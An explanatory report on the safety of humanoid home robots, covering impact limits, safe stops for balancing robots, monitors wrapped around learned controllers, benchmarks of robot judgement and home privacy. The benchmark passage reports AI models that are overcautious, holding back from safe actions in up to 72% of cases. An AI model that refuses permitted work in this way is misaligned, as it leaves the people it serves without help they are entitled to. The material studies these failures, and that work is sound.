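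1X's order page does not give the useful data, which would be the peak force and pressure on each part of a person's body, at stated speeds and with stated loads in the robot's hands. DGUV's guidance describes how to measure them. The tester fixes a measuring device in place, fits it with a spring and padding that imitate the relevant part of the body, and lets the robot hit it. The guidance does not cover household robots, but the test does not require a factory, and 1X could publish such results without revealing much about the robot's design. They would show how NEO compares with the adult limits, but not whether those limits suit a toddler.

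### The lawsuit against Figure

One public dispute concerns measured impact forces, though the measurements remain contested. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots for factories and homes. He sued Figure in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company dismissed several of his safety concerns because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly, and fired him days after he raised concerns with executives.

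Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel says he ran impact tests on Figure 02, an earlier model, and measured impacts twenty times higher than the threshold of pain. He estimated that the robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. His suit also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in a refrigerator's steel door. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, calls his allegations "falsehoods" and promises to discredit them in court.

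As of 6 December 2026, no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). The numbers are hard to judge from outside because Landymore's summary gives neither the baseline for "twenty times the threshold of pain" nor the robot's speed in the tests. The force would be 5,600 newtons if the baseline were the 280-newton chest limit and 2,200 newtons if it were the Magdeburg proposal for the breastbone. Figure has since introduced a new model, Figure 03, whose impact forces may differ.

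Still, the allegation is physically plausible, since a robot strong enough for factory work can hit very hard if nothing limits its speed. A trial may not settle how hard Figure's robots hit, because the court could decide the case largely on why the company fired Gruendel.

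## What counts as a safe stop

A limit on speed or force protects people only if it still holds when one of the robot's parts fails. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. The simplest example is the emergency stop, the red button on most factory machines.

Pressing the stop button triggers three steps. First, the button and its wiring detect the press. Next, a safety controller, a computer that constantly checks itself for faults, evaluates the signal and triggers the stop. Finally, two contactors, which are heavy switches, usually cut the power to the motors. Either one can do this alone, so the machine still stops if the other sticks. A gate switch or a light curtain can replace the button without changing the other two steps.

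### How often a stop may fail

Engineers rate the whole chain by its PFHD, the probability per hour that it fails dangerously. A contactor that welds shut is a dangerous failure because the machine could keep running after someone pressed the button, while a loose wire that stops the machine unnecessarily is only a nuisance.

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related controls of machines, sorts these chains into five performance levels, from a to e. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the rating depends on how much redundancy the chain has, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, how many such failures it detects by itself, and how well it resists a single cause, such as overheating, that could disable both channels at once.

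The permitted probabilities look tiny, but a popular home robot would run for a great many hours. A million robots that each worked 1,000 hours a year would accumulate a billion hours between them:

| Performance level | PFHD | Dangerous failures a year in a million robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 to 3,000 |
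| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | fewer than 100 |

ISO 10218 typically requires level d for the most important safety functions of industrial robots, according to a report by the humanoid study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025). Even at 10⁻⁷, the lowest failure rate in level d, the million robots would have about 100 dangerous failures a year.

A dangerous failure injures someone only if they need the stop while it is broken, fail to get out of the way, and are hit hard enough to be hurt. Suppose each robot works about three hours a day and tests its stop every morning, so that a broken stop goes unnoticed for an hour and a half of use on average. If a household needs the stop once in every 100 hours of use, the 100 failures a year across all million homes would leave someone without a working stop about 1.5 times a year. Without the test, a broken stop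 would go unnoticed until someone needed it, and nearly all 100 failures would end with a person in front of a robot that did not stop.

PFHD suits parts that wear out or break at random, but a robot can also hurt someone when every part is working. Its camera may not recognize a child under a blanket, or its foot may slip on a wet floor. IEEE argues that instability is better expressed as a success rate for particular movements in particular conditions than as failures per hour. Carmakers already analyse driverless cars this way, under a separate standard for systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

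### Stopping with and without power

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- category 0 cuts the power at once, and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt
- category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power
- category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the motors off. This suits an arm bolted to a factory floor, because its brakes hold the joints and it stays safe without electricity, software or supervision.

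A humanoid standing on two feet needs its motors to keep it upright, and it falls if they lose power mid-stride. Locking the joints may not prevent a fall, because the robot may not be balanced in the pose where they lock. IEEE advises engineers to assume it won't be.

An early version of Agility Robotics' Digit relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit could fall over when communication failed. Agility then added an onboard controller and a category 1 stop. This stop keeps the motors powered until Digit can stop without falling, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. The onboard controller provides safety functions at level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). That rating is useful evidence about the controller, but it doesn't show how reliably Digit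 keeps its balance while stopping.

A 30-kilogram robot releases 235 joules when it topples, roughly 150 times what an adult's chest can absorb within the industrial limit. The floor and the robot's own joints and padding would absorb much of that energy, and the robot might miss everyone. But the blow would stay within the chest limit only if less than 1% of the energy went into the chest, and a robot falling on a toddler could easily hit her head. Cutting the power and letting the robot fall may therefore do more harm than the danger that prompted the stop. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* gives the same warning about humanoids weighing 150 pounds (68 kilograms).

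### The link Siemens could not certify

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to find out where the usual methods fail. They set up a Unitree G1, a commercially available Chinese humanoid, in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. It walked between two points along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain covered the open side. If someone crossed the light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sent the robot a stop command over a wireless link. A program on the robot's computer received it and commanded Unitree's walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot could not move again until a person reset the system.

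For comparison, Siemens has a worked example of an emergency stop on a conventional machine. Ding and colleagues set its three links beside those of the humanoid's cell:

| Link | Conventional machine | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Humanoid's cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Emergency stop button | 0.9 | Light curtain and button; the same method applies |
| Evaluate | Safety controller | 5.0 | Safety controller; the same method applies |
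| React | Two contactors | 1.5 | Wireless link and balancing software; no figure |
| Whole chain | Level e | 7.4 | No figure |

The numbers are for the conventional machine, and Siemens would have to recalculate the first two links for the parts in the humanoid's cell, which it knows how to do. It has no method for calculating the last link, the reaction, because the G1's computer is ordinary hardware with no safety rating and Unitree's balancing software has no established failure rate. Without a figure for the reaction, Siemens can't calculate one for the whole chain, however good the light curtain is.

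This gap exists partly because Siemens was working with another company's robot. A maker that wrote its own balancing software and ran it on safety-rated computers could get further. It would still have to invent its own way to prove that the robot keeps its balance, because IEEE found no established tests to validate a balance function.

The conventional parts also respond faster than the robot can stop. The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, and the stop order normally takes about another tenth of a second to get through the controller and the wireless link. The robot then needs between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill, depending partly on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to put that foot down first, and it may topple if it brakes too hard.

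Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds in total. The standard formula for how far a light curtain must be from the hazard is:

S = K × T + C

K is a person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before they detect it. Even with C at zero, the distance is about 1.8 metres, longer than the shorter side of the cell. The system may also take up to 192 milliseconds to treat the wireless link as lost. Adding that full delay raises the stopping time to almost 1.3 seconds and the distance to 2 metres, without allowing for the robot walking towards the person.

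The Siemens team also deliberately broke the wireless connection in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. That is encouraging, but 12 successes are too few to rule out that the robot falls about one time in five. The team left full measurements of stopping distance and false alarms to a later study.

### A standard for robots that balance

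ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. When Agility's proposal for the standard went out for comment in Britain in early 2025, ISO had no such standard published or in development, according to the trade association MTA. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around.

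Work on the text began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a technology company in the working group. That would mean publication in mid-2028, although Automation World reported that completion was expected within four years, which would allow until 2029. By mid-2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee on a draft, which still needs a wider vote and final approval. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a planned European version, which could eventually matter for EU law.

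ISO's draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers only industrial workplaces and refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for household robots. ISO 13482 requires designers to minimize the risk of a robot overturning or falling, but for tests it refers to wheelchair stability standards, which, as IEEE points out, don't address a machine that balances itself and keeps changing its footing. The maker of a home humanoid could still use the balance tests from ISO 25785-1 once they exist, since slipping on a tiled floor is much the same problem in a kitchen as in a factory, but it would have to add its own tests for children and stairs.

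### Ways to avoid the fall

The simplest way around the problem is to put the robot on wheels. A robot with a wide base and a low centre of mass stays upright without power, so it can use a category 0 stop much as a factory arm does, provided its arms have brakes and don't drop what they are holding. Claims Journal reports that legged humanoids are less predictable and less safe near people than similar wheeled machines. For a home on one floor, wheels seem clearly the better choice.

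Wheeled robots can still tip over. A 30-kilogram robot with its weight centred over a base 50 centimetres wide will tip if a 15-kilogram child hangs from its outstretched arm, 55 centimetres beyond the edge of the base. A maker can foresee a child doing this, so the arm should give way under the load or the base should be heavier. Wheeled robots also can't climb stairs, which many buyers will want them to do.

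Making a legged robot lighter and shorter reduces the energy of a fall, but not enough. A robot with half the mass, whose centre of mass dropped half as far, would release a quarter of the energy, or 59 joules. That is still almost 40 times what the adult chest figure allows. Anything the robot was carrying would add to the falling weight.

Another approach is for the robot to sit or kneel when it has to stop. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility's Digit 5 dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If the robot can hold that pose without power, it has the same kind of safe state as a factory arm. The balancing software then has to work for only a second or two longer, instead of for as long as the robot stands there. A robot that stays standing also depends on its battery, and Digit 5's lasts 90 minutes.

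Kneeling still requires working motors and software on the way down. It also requires a clear floor, and a home may have a dog or a crawling baby behind the robot's knees. Agility's videos and announcements show that Digit 5 can kneel, but not how often it fails to.

Stopping can also cause a collision, and a robot could learn to predict when it will. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave a G1 humanoid a fallback program that brings it to a balanced standing pose. They recorded the robot doing a task, then simulated the fallback taking over at different moments. They used the results to train a neural network to estimate, while the robot is working, whether a stop would succeed. If the estimated chance gets too low, the robot can stop before it reaches a state from which it can't stop safely.

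In most of the unsafe stops in simulation, the robot's upper body hit something, often while its legs were still. The fallback program moved the arms to their standard pose without accounting for what was nearby, so in a kitchen they could hit a child in the face.

On five new runs of the real robot, the network recognized 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, but raised false alarms in 30.0% of those from which a stop would succeed. The correct answers came from simulated stops, so the test measures how well the network predicts the simulator. On simulated floors with more grip, where a sudden stop can tip the robot over its own feet, the network caught only 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8% on ordinary floors. Floors in homes also vary in grip, from tiles to rubber bath mats.

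With a stricter threshold, Sun and colleagues' network caught more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation but also rejected 38% of safe ones. SIL 2, a grade on a parallel scale that roughly corresponds to performance level d, limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour, so the share of correct predictions doesn't show that the network satisfies it, as Sun and colleagues argue it does. If a home robot got into one unsafe state a day and worked three hours a day, a network that missed one in 100 would fail about once every 300 hours. Level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the network, accept that it could reduce the risk but don't accept that it amounts to a certifiable argument.

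### Stopping on the stairs, in a doorway or with a person

A home lacks more of the safety chain than the Siemens cell did. It has no certified light curtain, so the maker also needs evidence that the robot's own sensors detect people reliably. Agility is developing human detection for Digit 5 on an NVIDIA safety computer, and this work may help later home robots.

An IEEE report rates the risks of general home assistants as moderate and lists mainly privacy, cybersecurity and overreliance. That rating seems too low for a robot on legs, because the report also concludes that stability is the biggest barrier to deploying humanoids.

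A robot on stairs has nowhere to kneel. If a 30-kilogram robot falls down a flight 2.5 metres high, it releases about 735 joules more than in a fall on level ground, and it may land on someone below. After most faults, the safest response is probably to finish the step and continue to the nearest landing, so a "stop" might take several more seconds of walking. A maker could instead keep the robot off stairs, but then legs would lose much of their advantage over wheels.

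A safe stop can also create a danger if the robot blocks an exit. Suppose there is a fire in the kitchen and the robot detects a person running towards it, so it kneels in the only doorway. An adult could probably drag a 30-kilogram robot aside, but a child or someone in a wheelchair might not be able to. The rule against automatic restart makes this worse. In the Siemens cell, somebody had to confirm that the robot could move again, which is sensible when a technician is nearby, but in a burning home the robot would stay in the doorway until someone confirmed. A home robot therefore needs to avoid stopping in doorways where it can, and people need a way to release its joints or wheels by hand. Letting it crawl clear would also help, but only if it could tell that nobody was underneath.

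The hardest case is a robot that is holding a person. Suppose a sensor fails while the robot is helping a frail man out of a chair. Cutting the power would drop him, and the robot might land on top of him. Freezing would leave him hanging from its arms. The best response is usually to lower him back into the chair, but that takes sensing, strength and balance, which may no longer be reliable after the fault. The international standard for assisted-living robots somewhat supports this approach, since it calls for robots with legs to be able to finish their intended tasks, according to IEEE.

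Aircraft carry duplicates of their critical systems so that a single fault does not stop them from flying. A care robot could have spare sensors, computers and motors too, though they would add cost and weight. A maker that can't afford them can program the robot to refuse to lift anyone. Even then, an unsteady person may grab its arm for support just as it starts to kneel.

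## Whether learned behaviour can be shown to be safe

A rule such as "never lift a person" protects people only if the robot's software recognizes when it is about to lift a person. In newer general-purpose robots, much of that software is a learned controller, which its makers train on data, such as recordings of people steering robots through chores, instead of writing out its rules. Engineers can study the circuit of an emergency stop and list the ways it might fail, but they cannot do the same with a learned controller, because all they have to study is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. Its maker therefore needs another way to show that it is safe.

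### From a request to a movement

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models, as Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. A reasoning model takes in the camera images and the spoken request, works out the steps and tracks progress. For each step it calls an action model, which converts images and words into motor commands. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the humanoid Apollo 2 walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

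Action models often produce movement in short chunks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which the robot carries out only the first part of each chunk, then takes in new images and predicts the next one, while a separate loop checks whether the task has succeeded or gone wrong. The robot does not revise its movement while it carries out that first part. If the part lasted half a second, a child running at 2 metres per second could cover a metre before the controller took her into account.

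### Why ordinary verification does not fit

Engineers verify a safety device by specifying what it must do and then testing whether it does. The specification for a light curtain can be one sentence: when something thicker than a stated size interrupts the beams, the output must switch off within a set number of milliseconds. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for "tidy the kitchen". It would have to cover how to tell whether white powder on the worktop is flour or dishwasher detergent, what to do with each, and thousands of other questions that nobody has thought of. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, attributes the problem to safety frameworks designed for predictable machines in controlled surroundings.

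Testing every situation is also impractical. If a kitchen varied in only 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether the lights are on or the dishwasher is open, there would be more than a million versions to test. Testing each for one minute would take about two years. If a light curtain stops a machine for a thick arm and a thin arm, a tester can usually assume it will also do so for one in between. The tester can't make the same assumption about a learned controller, which may handle two similar kitchens well and a third one badly.

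A maker can also change the controller after the sale, sending every robot a new version overnight. Retraining that improves towel folding may alter how the robot handles knives, so the old test results no longer strictly apply. Parada reports that Google DeepMind can adapt its smallest action model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Safety evidence from one robot body may not hold for another, however. Testing can still measure how often a particular version goes wrong, but showing that serious errors are very rare takes a great many hours.

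### Hitting, overlooking and misunderstanding

A learned controller can make a physical error, such as swinging its arm into someone it has detected, or a perceptual error, such as overlooking a child under a blanket. It can also make an error of meaning, in which it detects everything and moves gently but still does something dangerous. For example, it might pour limescale remover into a bucket of bleach, producing chlorine gas, or hand a three-year-old her grandmother's pills.

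Force limits and stop buttons were designed for physical errors. A force limit softens the blow if the robot's arm bumps into a child it has overlooked, but it does little if the robot sets a 10-kilogram box down on her. The box presses with about 98 newtons, which is within the industrial clamping limit for an adult's chest but could stop a toddler from breathing properly. Once the robot lets go, it exerts no force that could be limited. A stop button helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the robot mixes bleach with an acidic cleaner, the liquids will already be mixed by the time anyone smells the chlorine and stops it.

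A robot can cause harm by misunderstanding an ordinary request. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a humanoid to run a "nice and toasty" bath. If the robot takes the request too literally, it could run water that scalds an old person's skin within seconds, without touching anyone.

### A simple monitor around a complicated controller

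The usual remedy leaves the learned controller unproven and puts a much simpler program, the monitor, between it and the motors:

1. The controller proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor, running on a safety-rated computer, compares the proposal with fixed limits on speed, force and the area where the robot may move.
3. If the movement is within the limits, the monitor lets it through. Otherwise, the monitor slows it down, blocks it or starts a safe stop.

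The controller must not be able to change the limits or switch off the monitor. Engineers can then calculate a failure rate for the monitor and its sensors, as they do for an emergency stop, and the maker can update the controller without proving the monitor again. Google DeepMind (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for its on-device action model. A reasoning model checks whether actions make sense, conventional controllers handle balance, force and collision-free movement, and the robot's hardware has its own safety functions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier.

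The monitor works well against physical errors. If the controller commands an arm to swing at 2 metres per second, the monitor can cut the speed to 0.36, whatever the reason for the command. A legged robot is harder to restrain, because blocking a step halfway can make it fall.

How well a monitor protects against perceptual errors depends on its own sensors. A speed limit that always applies does not require the robot to know where people are, but a limit that applies only near people does. If the monitor uses the same learned camera software as the controller, both will miss a child that the software overlooks. A certified laser scanner does not depend on that software, but many scanners sweep a flat plane near the floor, so they would detect a toddler's legs but miss a child lying on the sofa.

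A monitor that checks speed, force and area can miss an error of meaning. Pouring limescale remover, for example, is slow, needs little force and takes place in the kitchen, where the robot is allowed to be. A maker could catch some of these errors by extending the area limit to keep the robot's hands out of the medicine cabinet and the cupboard under the sink. That check is simple enough for a monitor and probably worth having in every home robot, but it works only while the family puts medicines and chemicals away, and people leave pills on bedside tables.

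Blocking an action can also leave the danger in place. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that monitors which intercept forbidden actions abort the task, and that they struggle when a harmless instruction becomes dangerous during the work. If a monitor stops a robot that is heating a pan of oil, the hob stays on. The robot needs to turn off the heat before it stops, which requires it to understand the situation.

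### Too many people in the kitchen

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind reasoning model that stops a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. These stops may cause little delay in a warehouse aisle. Suppose, however, that a robot is working at a sink in the middle of one wall of a kitchen with 3 by 3 metres of floor, and has to stop whenever someone comes within 1.3 metres. That half-circle covers about 30% of the floor. With one person wandering evenly around the room, the robot stands still about 30% of the time, and with three people about 65%. With three people, a 15-minute job therefore takes about 43 minutes. The delay would probably be longer in a real home, because people also need to use the sink.

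The maker can foresee that owners will look for a way to turn the monitor off if the robot stops too often. The maker could let the robot slow down near people instead, but it would then have to show that the slow movements were gentle enough for a child.

### Testing a robot's judgement

Since a monitor cannot catch most errors of meaning, researchers have begun to measure how well the models judge everyday dangers. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They gave models a situation and an instruction, asked whether carrying it out was desirable, and compared the answers with people's. They also tested whether written rules for robots brought the models' answers closer to people's.

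*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, based partly on injury reports from American hospital emergency departments. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short AI-generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a limit on the robot, such as a maximum load. Groups of five people supplied the reference answers for the scenarios and videos.

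The best models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score for judging whether an action would raise or lower the risk was 74%. GPT-5's accuracy in recognizing risks was 40 percentage points lower on video, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. When the models had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A robot that acts too late fails to prevent the injury, and a walking person covers more than a metre in 0.75 seconds. When the models had to point to objects that respected the robot's limits, even the best broke the limit 38.6% of the time.

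Those models are now more than a year old. In November 2026, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested newer ones on 1,092 tasks that show a single image and 540 that show a sequence of images. The single-image tasks draw on only 351 images, most of which appear with several different instructions. The model has to choose a response: go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with safeguards. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call for a person. To score, it has to choose correctly, identify the danger and propose a workable next action. These are the results for sequences, which are closer to what a working robot faces:

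| Model | Whole decision right | Went ahead when it should have held back or added safeguards | Held back when it was safe to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B, built for robots | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, a small general model | 7.6% | 75.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B after safety training | 24.6% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

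The strongest models rarely go ahead with something dangerous, but they are overcautious, so a robot that followed their advice would annoy its owner much as a cautious monitor would. They also have trouble deciding what to do about a danger they have recognized. In sequences that called for safeguards, when GPT-6 Astra had chosen the right response and identified the risk, its proposed handling still failed 27.1% of the time.

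The small models do far worse, which is a problem because a robot needs a model small enough to answer quickly and keep working when the internet connection drops. After safety training, the small Qwen model did not wrongly go ahead in any sequence, but mostly because it had become overcautious.

Cui and colleagues tested only decisions, without a robot, using scenes made by an AI video generator. An AI model graded the explanations and proposed actions, and it agreed with human graders about 93% of the time. The grading was lenient in that a response passed if it included half of the necessary safeguards. A response that included turning the knife blade away but not waiting until the person was looking could still pass. When three other experts labelled a sample of the sequences, their majority choice matched the reference answer 91.7% of the time, so some reference answers are open to dispute.

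A benchmark score, even a much better one, is a different kind of evidence from a failure rate. Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case" (Robotics & Automation News, *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, 2026). Suppose a robot works three hours a day and meets one situation a day in which it should hold back or add safeguards. At Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 3.4%, it would wrongly go ahead about once every 88 hours. Most of those mistakes would hurt nobody, and the benchmark's situations may be harder than a typical day's. But if one mistake in a thousand caused an injury, the robot would injure someone about once every 88,000 hours, whereas performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours.

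People make these mistakes too. Jindal and colleagues cite 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023 and note that more than half of preventable deaths typically happen at home. A robot that judged danger better than a tired parent might make a home safer, and it seems unfair to hold it to a standard that no parent meets. However, parents make mistakes separately, whereas a million robots running the same controller version may all misread the same new bottle of cleaning fluid in the same week. Neither benchmark measures how well a parent would do on the same tasks, so they cannot settle whether a robot judges danger better than a parent.

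Another Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a reasoning model enforces safety rules on an action model, judges whether a task is possible and asks for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu call Gemini Robotics ER 2 their safest model. But Google DeepMind's official description of the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using it for safety-critical work, including in areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, that includes a kitchen with a toddler in it. A robot maker can therefore use the model's ability to notice people as an extra layer of protection, but would be unwise to present it as the safety function.

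### Three robots among the public

Tests of actual robots have focused on other errors. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, September 2026) reports a three-year evaluation of a litter-picking robot in a park, a sweeping robot in a station underpass and a talking robot in a library, all in Germany. Safety experts on the panel found that industrial test objects represent healthy adults at work, so they made new ones for the park to represent a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole and the thin chrome leg of a charcoal grill.

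The park robot's camera detected these objects in most trials but missed the grill leg. The camera was not safety-rated, so only the bumper counted as protection. The team drove the robot into force-measuring devices at its normal speed of 0.3 metres per second. They noted that it moved faster under remote control, fast enough to exceed the acceptable impact force. If a remote operator can take over a home robot, its monitor needs to limit the operator's commands as well as the learned controller's.

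The sweeping robot's certified laser scanner detected the test objects and the edge of a staircase. The emergency stops on both cleaning robots worked. The library robot never moved from its charging station, so it needed little testing.

Memmesheimer and colleagues give good examples of the harm that errors of meaning could do, though they did not test for such errors. A litter-picking robot might collect somebody's medical supplies, or knock over a grill and scatter the embers. Few standards cover such indirect harm, and the team says it struggled to test safety beyond stairs and obstacles.

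It also ended the safety tests after the controlled trials, on the grounds that the robots had not changed. That is reasonable for a stop button, but less so for a camera, whose performance depends on the light, the background and the crowd. The team did not systematically record which software versions the robots ran. When the software is learned, this makes it hard to say which version of the robot the results describe.

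### What a certified computer certifies

A maker could also put a learned model inside the safety function, for example to recognize people for the monitor. International guidance on this is new. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Unlike the report, the specification can set requirements. NVIDIA leads the group writing it and also sells computers for running learned models in safety functions. Until the specification is published, a maker will probably have to agree with its certifier, case by case, on much of the evidence it must provide.

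NVIDIA's Halos platform for robots includes a safety processor with its own power and clock, isolated from the chips that run AI models. Its basic operating software is certified to automotive safety standards. An accredited NVIDIA laboratory checks whether a robot maker has integrated these parts correctly, and an outside certifier then assesses the complete system. Agility is taking Digit's safety software and AI components through that inspection.

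Using a certified computer should save robot makers a lot of work, because they do not have to prove from scratch that it detects its own faults. They still have to show that their own application is safe, since the computer can run a person detector exactly as programmed and the detector can still fail to detect a child under a blanket.

NVIDIA also offers software that monitors for conditions in which a model becomes unreliable, such as a blocked camera, dimmed lights or images unlike the training data. When it raises an alarm, the system falls back on the robot's own safety functions. That would help in a kitchen at dusk, but the software may not raise an alarm for a blanket on a sofa, because that is a familiar sight.

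The same software can use fixed cameras to make a robot less cautious. Automated forklifts often crawl or stop inside trailers because their sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles. When cameras confirm that nobody is in the loading area, NVIDIA's system mutes the forklift's own safety stop, and reactivates it when a worker steps in. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. This approach would help little in a crowded kitchen, where the robot stops because people are there. Fixed cameras could do more to address perceptual errors at home. A camera on the living room wall might have recorded the child crawling under the blanket before the robot came in, but it would also watch the family's sofa all day.

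## Privacy inside the home

A living room camera can be secure against outsiders and still violate a family's privacy, because the company that runs it may see things the family would never show a stranger. Privacy here means that information flows only where the people it concerns would expect it to go. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a study of robot tutors, draws on this idea, called contextual integrity. Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who developed it, judges a flow of information by whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

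Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy. A man who tells his doctor that he is depressed has given up the secret but kept his privacy. He loses his privacy if the doctor's receptionist tells his employer.

The test of what people "expect" should be what they would consider proper in their own home, which may be much less data collection than they have learned to put up with. A company could announce that it films everything, and nobody should then be surprised when it does, but the announcement wouldn't make the filming proper. Some of the people interviewed about domestic social robots for *Is it always watching?* (2025) regarded data collection as inevitable but were still uncomfortable with it.

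Information can also go to the wrong person inside the home. 1X's NEO is meant to remember past conversations and keep grocery lists. If a teenager adds a pregnancy test to the list and her father asks the robot to read it out, she loses her privacy even though no data has left the house.

### One day's recordings

Suppose a couple with a toddler own a robot like NEO, and its cameras are running in the kitchen at breakfast. According to 1X, NEO has two 8.85-megapixel cameras that work at 90 frames a second, which together would produce about 1.6 billion pixels every second. That is far too much to send in full over a home connection, so software has to choose what to keep. If the robot uses each frame only to avoid the toddler and then discards it, nobody sees the video.

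A home robot's microphones also pick up speech. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) describes a feature that recognizes when somebody is addressing NEO. To do this, the software presumably has to process some speech meant for other people, such as a grandmother's phone call to her cardiologist. *For You, Not for Everyone* uses a distinction by Dietrich and colleagues between sensing, interpreting and sharing, which helps in comparing the privacy risks. A robot that senses the call but stores nothing is much less of a problem than one that keeps a transcript.

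While tidying, the robot updates its floor map. Anyone who sees the map could work out roughly how many people sleep in the house and which room has the cot. The owners may see some of this in the NEO app, which lets them monitor the robot while they are out.

A spoken request to a home robot, such as asking it to bring heart tablets, can reveal a medical condition. 1X says in *NEO Factory* (2026) that its robot perceives, reasons and makes decisions on board "without heavy cloud computing". An earlier investor profile, Segal's *1X* (2025), described a language model outside the robot that interpreted voice commands, so 1X may have changed the design. If spoken requests still go to a server, some of the company's engineers could see them, and so could the police with a warrant. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer interviewed for TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore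 prayers* (2025), warns that a search warrant or subpoena may reach data that owners believe is private.

In the afternoon, the robot has to fold laundry, which it cannot yet do, so the mother has booked a remote operator. The operator wears a virtual reality headset and sees the room through the robot's cameras, including the grandmother asleep beside the laundry basket. *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026) reports that 1X records these sessions for future learning, so the recording is kept after the chore is done.

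Labelling staff might see the recording next. They mark what each image shows, such as a sock, a hand or a box of tablets, so that a model can learn from it. Robot companies can hire contractors for this, sometimes in other countries. The labelled images then join recordings from other homes in a training set that the company's engineers can open.

The company then trains a model on the set and sends copies to other robots. Models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, a risk that none of the interviewees in *Is it always watching?* raised. A model that only produces movements is unlikely to reveal a face, but 1X also trains a "world model" that predicts what a robot would see next and could in principle reproduce a scene from somebody's home.

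Months later, the family asks the company to delete everything. The company can delete the recordings if it can find them, which is harder if it removed the family's name from them to protect the family's privacy. Any contractor would have to delete its copies too. The hardest part is removing what the trained model learned from the recordings. McGee says that training a model on someone's sensitive data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

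### The photographs from the test Roombas

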